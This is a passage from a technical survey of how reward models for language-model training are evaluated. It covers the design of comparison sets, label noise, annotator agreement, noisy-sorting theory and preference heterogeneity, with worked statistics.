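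Liu and colleagues compared their scores for four reward models with the results of PPO policies trained on those models, using mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench scores. This is weak evidence, since they used only four reward models and measured hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code.

A comparison set can also contain clues other than length. In the mathematics pairs of RewardBench, every chosen solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every rejected solution has it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The swap was one of 28 rewrites that should leave the correct order unchanged. Others paraphrased the text, added typos, put quotation marks around both responses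 or renamed the variables in a program.

The most accurate of the study's seven conventional reward models on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 rewrites. Some rewrites are traps, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program, and a developer may not care how a reward model handles those. But paraphrases and typing errors occur in any real use. *RMGAP* separately scores how stable a reward model's ranking is across paraphrases of the prompt, because a model can pick the best response and still reorder the others.

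Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models on the same data, one in the standard way and one with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On the original pairs, the standard model was 2 to 6 points more accurate in all four sections of RewardBench. On the rewritten pairs, the penalised model led by 3 to 4 points in three sections and trailed by 2 in safety. When each model selected the best of 64 responses, a Llama 3 judge preferred the penalised model's selections more often. So the model that scored higher on the original pairs was less useful in practice. However, the judge was the same language model that had written the training paraphrases.

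### From one wrong solution to nine

The mathematics section of RewardBench has other faults. People wrote its chosen solutions, and an early GPT-4 not trained on human feedback wrote the rejected ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) objects that the two kinds of solution look too different. People skip steps that a language model writes out, so a reward model can tell the solutions apart without checking the mathematics. The paper also argues that one wrong solution per problem is not enough to judge a reward model, and cites findings that about 20% of the annotations in the underlying dataset are wrong.

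Their replacement, RewardMATH, compares one correct solution with nine incorrect ones for each of 483 problems. The incorrect solutions come from 14 open and closed language models. The correct solution is a GPT-4 rewrite of the human one, which makes its form more like that of the incorrect solutions. Besides the strict score, the researchers report the more lenient mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the correct solution comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

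*AceMath* (2024) reports that accuracy exceeds 95% on the RewardBench pairs, while most reward models reach only about 30% or less on RewardMATH. Part of this drop occurs because RewardMATH requires the correct solution to outscore nine incorrect ones. If scores are normally distributed, a reward model that orders 95% of pairs correctly would do this about 76% of the time. A RewardMATH score of 30% corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 73%, so most of the drop must come from the responses themselves. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoids the effect of multiple comparisons by drawing one of the nine incorrect solutions at random, which restores a chance level of 50%.

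The order of the models changed too. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, one of the best models on the RewardBench pairs, scored lower on RewardMATH than Beaver-7b-v2.0, the worst model on those pairs. The quality of policies optimised against the reward models correlated strongly with RewardMATH scores but only weakly with RewardBench scores. But RewardMATH changed the form of the correct solution, the number of incorrect ones, their sources and the scoring rule at once, so we can't tell from these results which change mattered.

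### A measure of overoptimisation

To separate these changes, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 test designs in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They judged each design by how well its scores predicted overoptimisation, in which optimising for a higher reward model score eventually lowers true quality.

Their measure, γ, comes from best-of-N sampling. A policy writes 1,024 solutions to each of 500 high-school mathematics problems. For increasing values of N, the reward model picks its favourite among N solutions, and the researchers record how often that solution is correct. They plot the result against $x$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between best-of-N sampling and the original policy:

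$$x=\sqrt{\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}}$$

They then fit a curve of the form $x(\alpha-\beta x)$, which can rise and then fall. If $f$ is the curve for selection by the true standard, $g$ the curve for selection by the reward model and $k$ the largest value of $x$, then

$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k|f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

A γ of 0 means the reward model selects as well as the true standard does. An invented example uses $f(x)=x(0.30-0.06x)$ and $g(x)=x(0.20-0.07x)$ up to $k=2.4$. The areas under the curves are 0.587 and 0.253, so γ is 0.57. The reward model's curve peaks at $x=1.43$, or about 20 solutions. In the experiment, γ ranged from 0.42 for the best reward model to 0.99 for the worst.

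The name "degree of overoptimisation" is slightly misleading, because the measure, γ, captures how much quality best-of-N sampling loses relative to the ideal, whether or not quality ever falls. For example, a reward model whose curve never declines but always stays at half the height of the ideal one has a γ of 0.5. A close relationship between γ and best-of-64 results on the same problems is therefore almost guaranteed. The relationship with PPO results is more informative, and there γ accounted for over 70% of the variation. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 solutions per reward model, so a smaller test that predicts it would save a great deal of computation.

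### What the 16 designs showed

The researchers tested 14 reward models. Nine were conventional, and five were process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The tables give r², the share of the variation in γ that a straight-line fit to the test scores accounts for. The policy is MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, and the true standard is whether the answer is correct. Eight designs use a single pair per problem:

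| Source of the rejected solution | Chosen solution written by a person | Chosen solution rewritten by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without feedback training | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| One drawn from varied models | 0.25 | 0.82 |

The other eight use several responses:

| Chosen | Rejected | Strict score | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restylings of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 | – |
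| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from varied models | 0.92 | – |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from varied models | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Three restylings of one solution | Three restylings of one solution | – | 0.41 |
| Three restylings of one solution | Three from varied models | – | 0.68 |
| Three from varied models | Three from varied models | 0.94 | 0.89 |

With one rejected solution from varied models, rewriting the human solution step by step to match the form of the machine-written ones raised r² from 0.25 to 0.82. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407. This difference in length may not fully explain the improvement, because rewriting also changes the wording and the number of steps.

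The scores of individual reward models show what went wrong in the original design:

| Reward model | Human v. early GPT-4 | Rewritten v. early GPT-4 | Rewritten v. varied models | Best-of-64 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 87.8 | 67.5 | 37.8 |
| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1 | 20.2 | 50.6 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4 | 65.2 | 88.9 | 52.8 |

The Oasst model fell from 95.1% to 20.2% when only the wording of the correct solutions changed. A preference for short solutions could explain the drop. Against varied models it does no better than chance, and it is the worst of the 14 at picking a correct solution from 64. Yet in the first column it scores almost 29 points above the Qwen model, a gap of about 12 standard errors with 500 problems. Adding more problems would not correct that order.

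The source of the rejected solutions also matters. When they all came from a single model, r² ranged from 0.50 with Gemma 2 to 0.75 with Mixtral, excluding the early GPT-4. Drawing them from varied models gave 0.82, and a second random draw matched that to within 0.001. Every language model has habits that some reward models score higher and others score lower. Mixing sources lets these effects partly cancel, because the same habit no longer affects every problem.

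Restyling one rejected solution is a poor substitute for using solutions from different models. Three rejected solutions from different models gave an r² of 0.92, while three restylings of one GPT-4o solution gave 0.21. Some of that gap may come from using GPT-4o as the source, because no design used a single incorrect GPT-4o solution without restyling it. Differences in length between the styles don't seem to be the cause, because r² fell from 0.41 to 0.34 when Kim and colleagues kept only the pairs with matching styles from the three-by-three restyled design.

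The number of rejected solutions mattered least. Going from one to three raised r² from 0.82 to 0.92, and going from three to nine raised it only to 0.94. These gains overstate the effect of number alone, because adding rejected solutions also makes a high strict score harder to achieve.

The published averaged scores against nine rejected solutions look like mean reciprocal ranks, not average pairwise accuracies. Beaver-7b-v2.0 scored 26.6% on this design but 48.0% on single pairs from a similar pool of solutions. Averaging over nine pairs should have left its score near 48%, whereas a random order of ten solutions has a mean reciprocal rank of 29%. The averaged score's r² of 0.85, barely above that of a single pair, therefore may not isolate the effect of using more comparisons, as a true average would in principle. It is safer to compare strict and averaged scores in the three-by-three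 design, where the published figures are plausible pairwise accuracies.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy, the correlations were lower but the pattern was similar. Comparing a human solution with one from varied models gave an r² of 0.22. This rose to 0.60 with rewriting, 0.74 with three rejected solutions and 0.80 with nine. Using three restylings gave an r² of 0.07.

### Strict scores for selection, averaged scores for training

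The scoring rule that best predicts γ does not best predict the results of reinforcement learning. The following values of r² for the three-by-three design with varied models come from the scores that Kim and colleagues published for each reward model:

| Score | γ | Best-of-64 accuracy | Accuracy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Averaged | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

In this design, the strict score requires all three correct solutions to outscore all three incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that best-of-N sampling benefits from precision at the top of the ranking, while PPO needs a stable learning signal across many responses. That fits how the two methods use scores, but the PPO evidence is limited. It covers ten reward models, and the resulting policies' accuracies on 500 problems range only from 26.0% to 30.2%, each with a margin of error of about 4 points.

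The researchers interpret the result as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They warn against tuning a benchmark until it predicts γ perfectly, because γ depends on choices such as the optimisation method. The warning is sound, although Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain the table. γ is a best-of-N measure, so a test that predicts it well is a test for best-of-N sampling. Someone who plans to train a policy should use the averaged score, or report both.

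Kim and colleagues also tested a design for code and safety that used three chosen and three rejected responses from varied models, with the averaged score. For nine reward models, this design predicted best-of-16 results on code better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. On safety, its rank correlation with the results was above 0.6, while RM-Bench's was strongly negative. The straight-line fit for safety was not significant, which the researchers attribute to the language model that judged the responses.

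### Which ranks to compare, and whose responses

A tester who has matched the responses correctly still has to decide how good the chosen and rejected ones should be. Wen and colleagues studied this choice using their ten reward models, each of which took a turn as the reference. They sorted many responses to each prompt by the reference's scores, divided the ranking into bins and drew the chosen and rejected responses from different bins. For each combination of bins, they built 64 test sets and measured how well accuracy predicted the quality of the optimised policies.

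The most predictive tests compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-N sampling, and very good responses with middling ones for PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO changes the policy more aggressively, so the policy produces responses near the top of the original ranking, where the reward model has to make finer distinctions. The explanation is plausible, but the PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Middling responses may matter more when a developer uses a strong penalty.

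It seems natural to take the test responses from the policy that the developer intends to optimise, since those are the responses the reward model will score. Wen and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B as the policy:

| Source of the test responses | Rank correlation, best-of-N | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, the policy itself | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
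| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Original RewardBench pairs, from many sources | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The policy's own responses gave the best predictions for PPO and the worst for best-of-N sampling. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between draws, which had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05. The RewardBench pairs gave the best predictions for best-of-N sampling, perhaps because they are varied, although RewardBench also selects its pairs in other ways that could explain the result. A developer therefore doesn't have to collect new responses for each policy, at least if the existing ones come from several models of similar ability.

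Choosing prompts from the same category as the downstream task helps in some cases. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. For PPO, matching the category brought no consistent benefit, and on mathematics it gave the lowest correlation of all, at 0.15. Wen and colleagues suspect that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO training.

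### Hard pairs made to order

Recent comparison sets are designed to remove superficial clues about which response is better. *HARVE* (2026) builds RewardHackBench from 784 new pairs on law, policy and compliance and 419 general pairs from an older test. For each new pair, GPT-5-mini rewrote a good response to add one targeted fault while keeping its length, structure and register, and human reviewers checked the result. A preference for long or formal answers therefore doesn't help a reward model choose correctly in the new pairs.

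Such pairs are matched like those that worked well in the mathematics experiment, but they lack variety because one language model wrote all the new faults. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) addresses this in Plan-RewardBench, which tests how well reward models judge the work of AI agents over many steps. Its rejected responses include natural mistakes by several models, responses with errors inserted by fixed rules, such as a wrong budget figure or a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and high-scoring responses with one small edit. Reporting accuracy separately for each source would let a developer weight the results by how often each kind of mistake occurs in use.

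Other designers select pairs by difficulty from a larger pool. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) tested three small models on all the pairs and kept mainly those of medium difficulty, since very easy and very hard pairs don't distinguish between reward models. Pairs that were hard for the small models also tended to be hard for other models.

Selecting hard pairs raises the share of wrong labels, because a mislabelled pair looks like a hard one. Suppose 5% of the labels in the pool are wrong and a filtering model identifies the better response in 85% of pairs. The model then disagrees with the label on 18.5% of pairs: 4.25% where the model is right and the label is wrong, and 14.25% where the model is wrong and the label is right. If the tester keeps only these pairs, the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 23%, and a perfect reward model would agree with only 77% of the labels.

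## How many judgements the reference ordering needs

Labellers sometimes pick the worse response of a pair. A reward model that orders that pair correctly is then scored as wrong, and one that makes the same mistake is scored as right. Collecting more judgements per pair makes the labels more reliable, but those judgements could be used on new pairs instead.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Let $a$ be a reward model's true accuracy and $e$ the share of pairs with the wrong label. If the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

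$$a_{\text{obs}}=a(1-e)+(1-a)e=a(1-2e)+e$$

With a quarter of the labels wrong, a reward model that is 90% accurate scores 70%, and a perfect one scores 75%.

If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, a true accuracy gap of $\delta$ between two reward models shrinks to $(1-2e)\delta$. The models' disagreement rate stays the same because it doesn't depend on the labels. The number of pairs needed for a given power therefore grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is 1.6 if 10% of labels are wrong and 4 if 25% are. At 25%, comparing two models that disagree on 10% of pairs and differ by 2 points in accuracy takes about 7,800 pairs instead of 2,000.

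A tester who knows $e$ can solve the formula for $a$. One way to estimate $e$ is to have two people label the same pairs. If each errs independently on a share $e$, they agree on a share $A=(1-e)^2+e^2$, so

$$e=\frac{1-\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Labelling 1,000 pairs twice lets us estimate a labelling error rate of 25% only to within about 3 points. With that uncertainty, an observed accuracy of 70% could mean a true accuracy from 86% to 95%, and sampling error in the 70% widens the range further.

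Label errors also tend to cluster. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Suppose 60% of pairs are easy, with 5% of their labels wrong, and 40% are hard, with 35% wrong, for an average of 17%. A reward model that orders 98% of the easy pairs and 70% of the hard ones correctly has a true accuracy of 87% and an observed accuracy of 78%. Correcting the observed accuracy with the average error rate gives 93%, which is too high. If a second model is 5 points more accurate on the hard pairs and equally accurate on the easy ones, its true lead is 2 points but its observed lead is 0.6. Detecting that lead takes about 11 times as many pairs as with perfect labels, while a calculation from the average error rate gives 2.3 times.

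The correction also fails if the reward model has learned the labellers' mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences from Anthropic, are wrong. If those errors were random, a perfect reward model would agree with 61% of the labels. But in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a model on HH-RLHF, and it agreed with 68% of the labels in the test split. Either the estimate is too high or the model reproduces some of the errors.

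Song and colleagues also searched that test split of 8,552 pairs for wrong labels. They flagged 450 pairs for which a language model's confidence in the label changed unusually after it saw similar examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as arbitrator, judged the label wrong in 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. These rates depend on how strict the arbitration is. Gemini alone confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three arbitrators from different companies agreed on only 118, and all three on 38. Three other language models contradicted the label on 73 to 83% of the 191 pairs, compared with about 37% of the whole split. The test probably penalises these models for good judgement on the 191 pairs, although Song and colleagues concede that the models and arbitrators may share the same biases.

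Wrong labels compound in one-versus-many comparisons just as a judge's random errors do. If each of the nine comparisons in an item has an independent 5% chance of being mislabelled, a perfect reward model gets a strict score of 63% and an averaged score of 95%. The strict score falls less if the errors come from bad chosen responses, because several errors then fall in the same item.

Malik and colleagues therefore checked labels differently in each domain of RewardBench 2. For mathematics, they found candidate correct answers by majority vote and then checked every item by hand. For factuality, they had two language models judge each response and kept it only if both agreed. If two judges are each right 85% of the time and make errors independently, they agree on about three quarters of responses, and 3% of those shared verdicts are wrong. However, the discarded quarter probably contains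 many of the responses that are hardest to judge.

### How often judges agree

For RMB, Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against three human annotators on a sample of 200 pairs, with no ties allowed. GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 75.4% of pairs for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. People make mistakes too, so these figures don't show that a quarter of GPT-4's labels are wrong. If both sides err equally often and independently, 75.4% agreement implies that each is wrong on 14% of pairs.

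The same check on RewardBench gave 74.8% for helpfulness and 89.1% for harmlessness. The harmlessness figure is higher because RewardBench's harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, while RMB also includes pairs in which both responses are harmless and one is better.

Agreement between people varies widely in newer studies. In *LegalRewardBench*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had two people independently label each pair in a sample of legal pairs. They agreed on 79.2% of pairs, or 83.9% with ties left out. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time.

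Some papers report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When both answers are equally common, an agreement rate of $A$ gives a kappa of $2A-1$. *Aligning Agents via Planning* reports kappas of 0.71 to 0.86 for two people judging the work of AI agents, which by this formula correspond to 86 to 93% agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89, but its version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale, so it doesn't convert to a percentage of pairs on which people agree.

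| Judgement | Agreement | Error per judge, if equal and independent |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, GPT-4 and humans (Zhou and colleagues) | 75.4% | 14% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-4 and humans (Zhou and colleagues) | 78.0% | 13% |
| Legal answers, two humans, no ties (Huang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 9% |
| Agents' work, two humans (*Aligning Agents via Planning*) | 86–93% | 4–8% |
| Persuasiveness, two humans (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56.0% | 33% |

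Researchers can measure errors directly when a question has a known answer. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, used three sets of judgements by online workers. The workers were wrong in 17% of comparisons of distances between cities, 20% of comparisons of piano notes and 40% of comparisons involving spelling mistakes.

Agreement rates can also show when a test can no longer measure improvement. The best model on the legal test, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 86.9%, close to the 86.1% rate at which people agreed with the automatic labels when ties were excluded. When Huang and colleagues gave the model a reference answer for each question, it scored 91.8%, so wrong labels can't account for all of its earlier errors, unless mistakes in the reference answers misled both the labellers and the model.

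In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), annotators ranking long research reports agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their conflicts. Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague. Either way, the verdicts are no longer independent, so the 85% can't go into the formula for $e$.

### Several votes on one pair

If $r$ judges vote independently, each right with probability $q$, and $r$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

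$$\sum_{k=(r+1)/2}^{r}\binom{r}{k}q^k(1-q)^{r-k}$$

Condorcet made this argument about juries in 1785. Better labels reduce the number of pairs needed to separate two reward models but require more judgements per pair. The table gives both numbers for judges who are right 75% of the time, relative to the number of pairs needed with perfect labels.

| Votes per pair | Majority right | Pairs needed | Judgements needed |
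|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 84% | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 95% | 1.2 | 11.1 |

If new pairs are free, the best use of a budget is one vote per pair. Three votes per pair are better than one if a new pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a judgement. Five votes become better than three at about 3 times the cost of a judgement, and nine better than five at about 9 times. A tester with a log full of chat prompts should therefore label new pairs, while one who has to commission research reports before anybody can compare them should collect more votes on each pair.

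Repeated judgements also make sense when the tester can't add pairs, or needs to measure accuracy rather than just rank two models. They are useful too for strict scores and for comparison sets selected for difficulty, where wrong labels distort the results most.

The table assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time on half of the pairs and 55% on the other half. One vote is still right 75% of the time on average, but three votes raise this only to 78%, and nine to 81%. The gains are small because one vote is usually enough for the easy pairs and nine are too few for the hard ones.

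Language models trained on similar text can also make the same mistakes, which makes their combined votes less reliable. Zhou and colleagues had two language models with about 70 billion parameters vote ten times each on the RMB pairs, then weighted each pair by how strongly the 20 votes agreed. The weighted scores predicted best-of-N results no better than the unweighted ones. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three human experts on 75.3% of 100 samples, while a majority vote of three AI judges agreed with the experts' majority on 69.2%. The difference is within the margin of error, but there was no sign that voting helped, and adding a weaker judge can make a majority vote less accurate.

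A tester can save votes by stopping early. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) describes a standard rule that starts with even odds between two responses and updates them after every vote. If judges are right 75% of the time, each vote multiplies the odds by 3 in favour of the response it supports. Stopping when one response leads by three votes gives odds of 27 to 1, so the result is right 96.4% of the time. This takes 5.6 votes on average, whereas a tester who fixed the number of votes in advance would need 11 for the same reliability.

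### Putting ten responses in order

Ten responses form 45 pairs, but a tester with an infallible judge doesn't need to compare all of them. The responses have 3,628,800 possible orders, and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. Since 3,628,800 lies between $2^{21}$ and $2^{22}$, finding the full order takes at least 22 comparisons. Finding only the best response takes 9, because each of the others has to lose once.

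Methods that use this few comparisons are unreliable when the judge errs 25% of the time. In a knockout tournament, the best of ten responses has to win three or four rounds, so its chance of winning the tournament is only 42% or 32%. Sorting with 22 comparisons also leaves no extra comparisons for catching mistakes.

One remedy is to repeat each of the 22 comparisons until one side leads by five votes. Each comparison then takes 9.9 votes on average and is wrong 0.4% of the time, so the whole order is right 91% of the time, at a cost of about 218 votes. Gu and Xu proved how many votes the best possible method needs for a long list of $n$ items if each vote is wrong with probability $p$:

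$$\left(\frac{1}{1-h(p)}+\frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}\right)n\log_2 n$$

Here $h(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of one vote. The first term covers the comparisons needed to find roughly where each item belongs, and the second covers those needed to put neighbours in the right order. The factor in front of $n\log_2n$ is 2.3 at an error rate of 10% and 6.6 at 25%. The result is exact only in the limit of very long lists, but for ten items at a 25% error rate it also happens to give about 218 comparisons.

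Repeating a comparison helps only if the new verdict can differ from the old one. In *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) studied the case where each pair gets only one verdict, which is right with probability at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$. In that case, we can't expect to recover the true order. If every verdict is equally reliable, two items adjacent in the true order have the same chance of beating any third item, so only their direct comparison can separate them, and it may be wrong.

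Braverman and Mossel choose the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts, and they proved that it is very likely to be close to the true order. The average item is off by a number of places that doesn't grow with the length of the list, and the worst item by a number that grows only as $\log n$. About $n\log n$ comparisons are enough, with a constant that depends on $\gamma$. Finding the order with the fewest contradictions is hard for long lists in general, but with ten responses a computer can try every order.

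*Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) bounds how far any item can end up from its true place under a fast method that compares randomly drawn pairs. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. Braverman and Mossel (2009), in *Sorting from Noisy Information*, extended the earlier guarantee to annotators who each rank the whole list imperfectly.

### Close neighbours and the top of the list

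A fixed error rate is a convenient assumption, but judges make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal. The number of votes needed for a majority to be right 95% of the time rises steeply as the preference weakens:

| Share of judges who prefer the better response | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 9 |
| 60% | 65 |
| 55% | 270 |
| 51% | 6,800 |

If the share of votes for the better response in a pair is half as far from 50%, it takes about four times as many votes to identify that response with the same confidence. A full reference ordering of many responses contains several close pairs, and these can take up most of the available votes.

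Shah and Wainwright analysed the simplest way to combine comparisons, which is to count how many each item wins. They give each item a score $\tau$, the probability that it beats a randomly drawn item. To identify the top $k$ of $n$ items from randomly chosen pairs, the number of comparisons has to be of the order of

$$\frac{n\log n}{(\tau_k-\tau_{k+1})^2}$$

Only the gap at the cut affects the rate. Counting wins achieves this rate for any pattern of preferences, and no other method can do better across all patterns. The theorem is not much use for planning, however, because the number of comparisons that guarantees success is about 3,000 times the number below which the proof rules it out.

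Counting wins can also be wasteful. Suppose judges err on 25% of all pairs, however close the two responses are in quality, and compare each of the 45 pairs once per round. Ranking by win counts would then take about 41 rounds, or 1,800 comparisons, to put two given neighbours in the right order with 95% probability. Using only the direct comparisons between those two would take 9 rounds, because the other comparisons would only add noise.

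Counting wins has the advantage of needing few assumptions. Shah and Wainwright compared it with a method built for the Bradley–Terry model on simulated lists of 500 items. Both methods found the top 125 when the data followed that model. When a single item broke the pattern by beating the first quarter of the items and losing to the rest, the Bradley–Terry method failed but counting still worked. Counting was also more accurate on the online workers' judgements.

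Most tests of reward models need only some clearly good and some clearly bad responses. If ten scores are evenly spaced, the gaps between the top three and the bottom three are at least five times as wide as those between neighbours, so telling the two groups apart takes about one twenty-fifth as many comparisons as ordering neighbours. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) shows that when the gaps between neighbours are about $1/n$, allowing $h$ wrong items in the top group also reduces the number of comparisons, by a factor proportional to $h$.

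Choosing each pair based on earlier results can save more comparisons. In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) compare every undecided item with a random opponent in each round. They stop testing an item once its win rate is clearly on one side of the cut. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed is the sum of $1/\text{gap}^2$ over all items, where the gap is the item's distance from the other side of the cut.

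Suppose ten responses have win rates of 95%, 85% and so on down to 5%, and the tester wants to find the best one. The terms are 100 for the best response, 100 for the second, 25 for the third and 11 for the fourth. All ten add up to 254, compared with 1,000 if the tester spreads the comparisons evenly. For a full order the total is also 1,000, because every response has a neighbour 10 points away. Heckel and colleagues proved that assuming a Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of comparisons by at most another logarithmic factor, unless judges are nearly unanimous about some pairs. In that case, methods based on sorting need far fewer comparisons.

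### Cycles and ties

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring a judge's consistency by counting circular triples, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If item $i$ wins $w_i$ of its comparisons with the other $n-1$ items, the number of circular triples is

$$\binom n3-\sum_i\binom{w_i}{2}$$

When five responses have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, seven of their ten triples are consistent and three are circular. Coin tosses would produce 2.5 circular triples on average, so this judge shows no sign of having a consistent order.

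If a judge errs independently on a share $e$ of pairs, a share $e(1-e)$ of the triples is circular. This share is 9% when the error rate is 10%, and 19% when it is 25%. A tester can therefore estimate random error from one judge's verdicts alone. This method does not detect systematic error, since a judge who always picks the longer response never produces a cycle.

Once a cycle appears, the tester has to break it or accept a tie. Choosing the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts doesn't settle a single circular triple, because three different orders each contradict just one. Treating the responses as tied, as CheemsBench does, loses some information but avoids an arbitrary label. More votes will usually resolve a cycle caused by careless errors.

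Extra votes, however, cannot resolve genuine ties. If a share $t$ of the pairs are ties and the labeller has to choose anyway, every reward model scores 50% on those pairs on average, so a perfect one averages $1-t/2$ overall. With 20% ties, it averages 90%, the same as with 10% wrong labels.

Letting judges declare a tie separates opposite verdicts from cases where only one judge sees a difference. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research proposals gave the same verdict in only 44% of cases, but they picked opposite winners in 10%. In the remaining 46%, only one of them saw a tie. Forcing a choice would have turned many of those cases into opposite verdicts.

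Test designers disagree about whether to keep pairs with close scores. Huang and colleagues kept a pair only if the chosen response's automatic score was at least 10% higher and a human then confirmed the order. *DeepResearch RewardBench* excludes pairs more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale, to keep the test hard. That rule retains the pairs most likely to be ties or mislabelled, so human checks matter more for them.

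### When people want different things

Cycles can also arise without any error. If one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, each is consistent. Yet two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Asking more people with the same mix of tastes only makes the cycle more certain.

Differences in taste can also make a clear majority misleading. Suppose response A gives 30% of users 1 unit more benefit than B and gives the other 70% 0.3 units less. On average, A is better by 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.09 units. If each user chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model whose score difference is four times the difference in benefit, the first group picks A 98% of the time and the second 23%. A then gets about 46% of the votes, so even a sample of a million users with one vote each would rank B first.

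No analysis of those votes can fix this. If all users had the same taste and preferred B by 0.04 units, A would also get 46% of the votes, but B would be better. Distinguishing the two populations takes at least two votes per person. With two, 33% of users would pick A both times in the divided population, compared with 21% in the uniform one.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang showed in 2025 that one comparison per user can be too few, however many users take part. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many are enough. They rank language models by their average benefit over users and tasks, and $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in that average between any two models. For each combination of user and task, the user compares two models $d$ times.

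An obvious method is to estimate each user's preference from their $d$ votes, clip the estimate to the possible range and average over users. Clipping biases the estimates by order $1/\sqrt d$, because a user whose true preference is at the upper edge of the range can be underestimated but not overestimated. Averaging over more users doesn't remove this bias, so the method needs about $1/\Delta^2$ repeats per user.

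Aiyer and Shao's better methods use the fact that a user's preference is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that this user picks A. It can be written as a series:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $p^k$ is the probability that A wins $k$ votes in a row, which $k$ votes can estimate without bias. With $d$ votes, a tester can estimate the first $d$ terms. The remainder shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, so about $\log(1/\Delta)$ votes per user are enough. If the gap is ten times smaller, each user has to cast a fixed number of extra votes instead of 100 times as many.

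They also proved that no method can succeed with fewer than order $\log(1/\Delta)$ votes per user. From $d$ votes per user, a tester can learn only the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^d$. Two populations can match in all of these and still have opposite average preferences, although the largest possible difference between those average preferences shrinks exponentially with $d$.

The logarithm leaves out a constant that depends on how decisive users are. If the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula equals the difference in benefit, ten votes per user keep the bias of the series method below 0.022. If the score difference is four times the difference in benefit, as in the example above, the same guarantee takes about 125 votes per user. The number of users still has to grow as $1/\Delta^2$.

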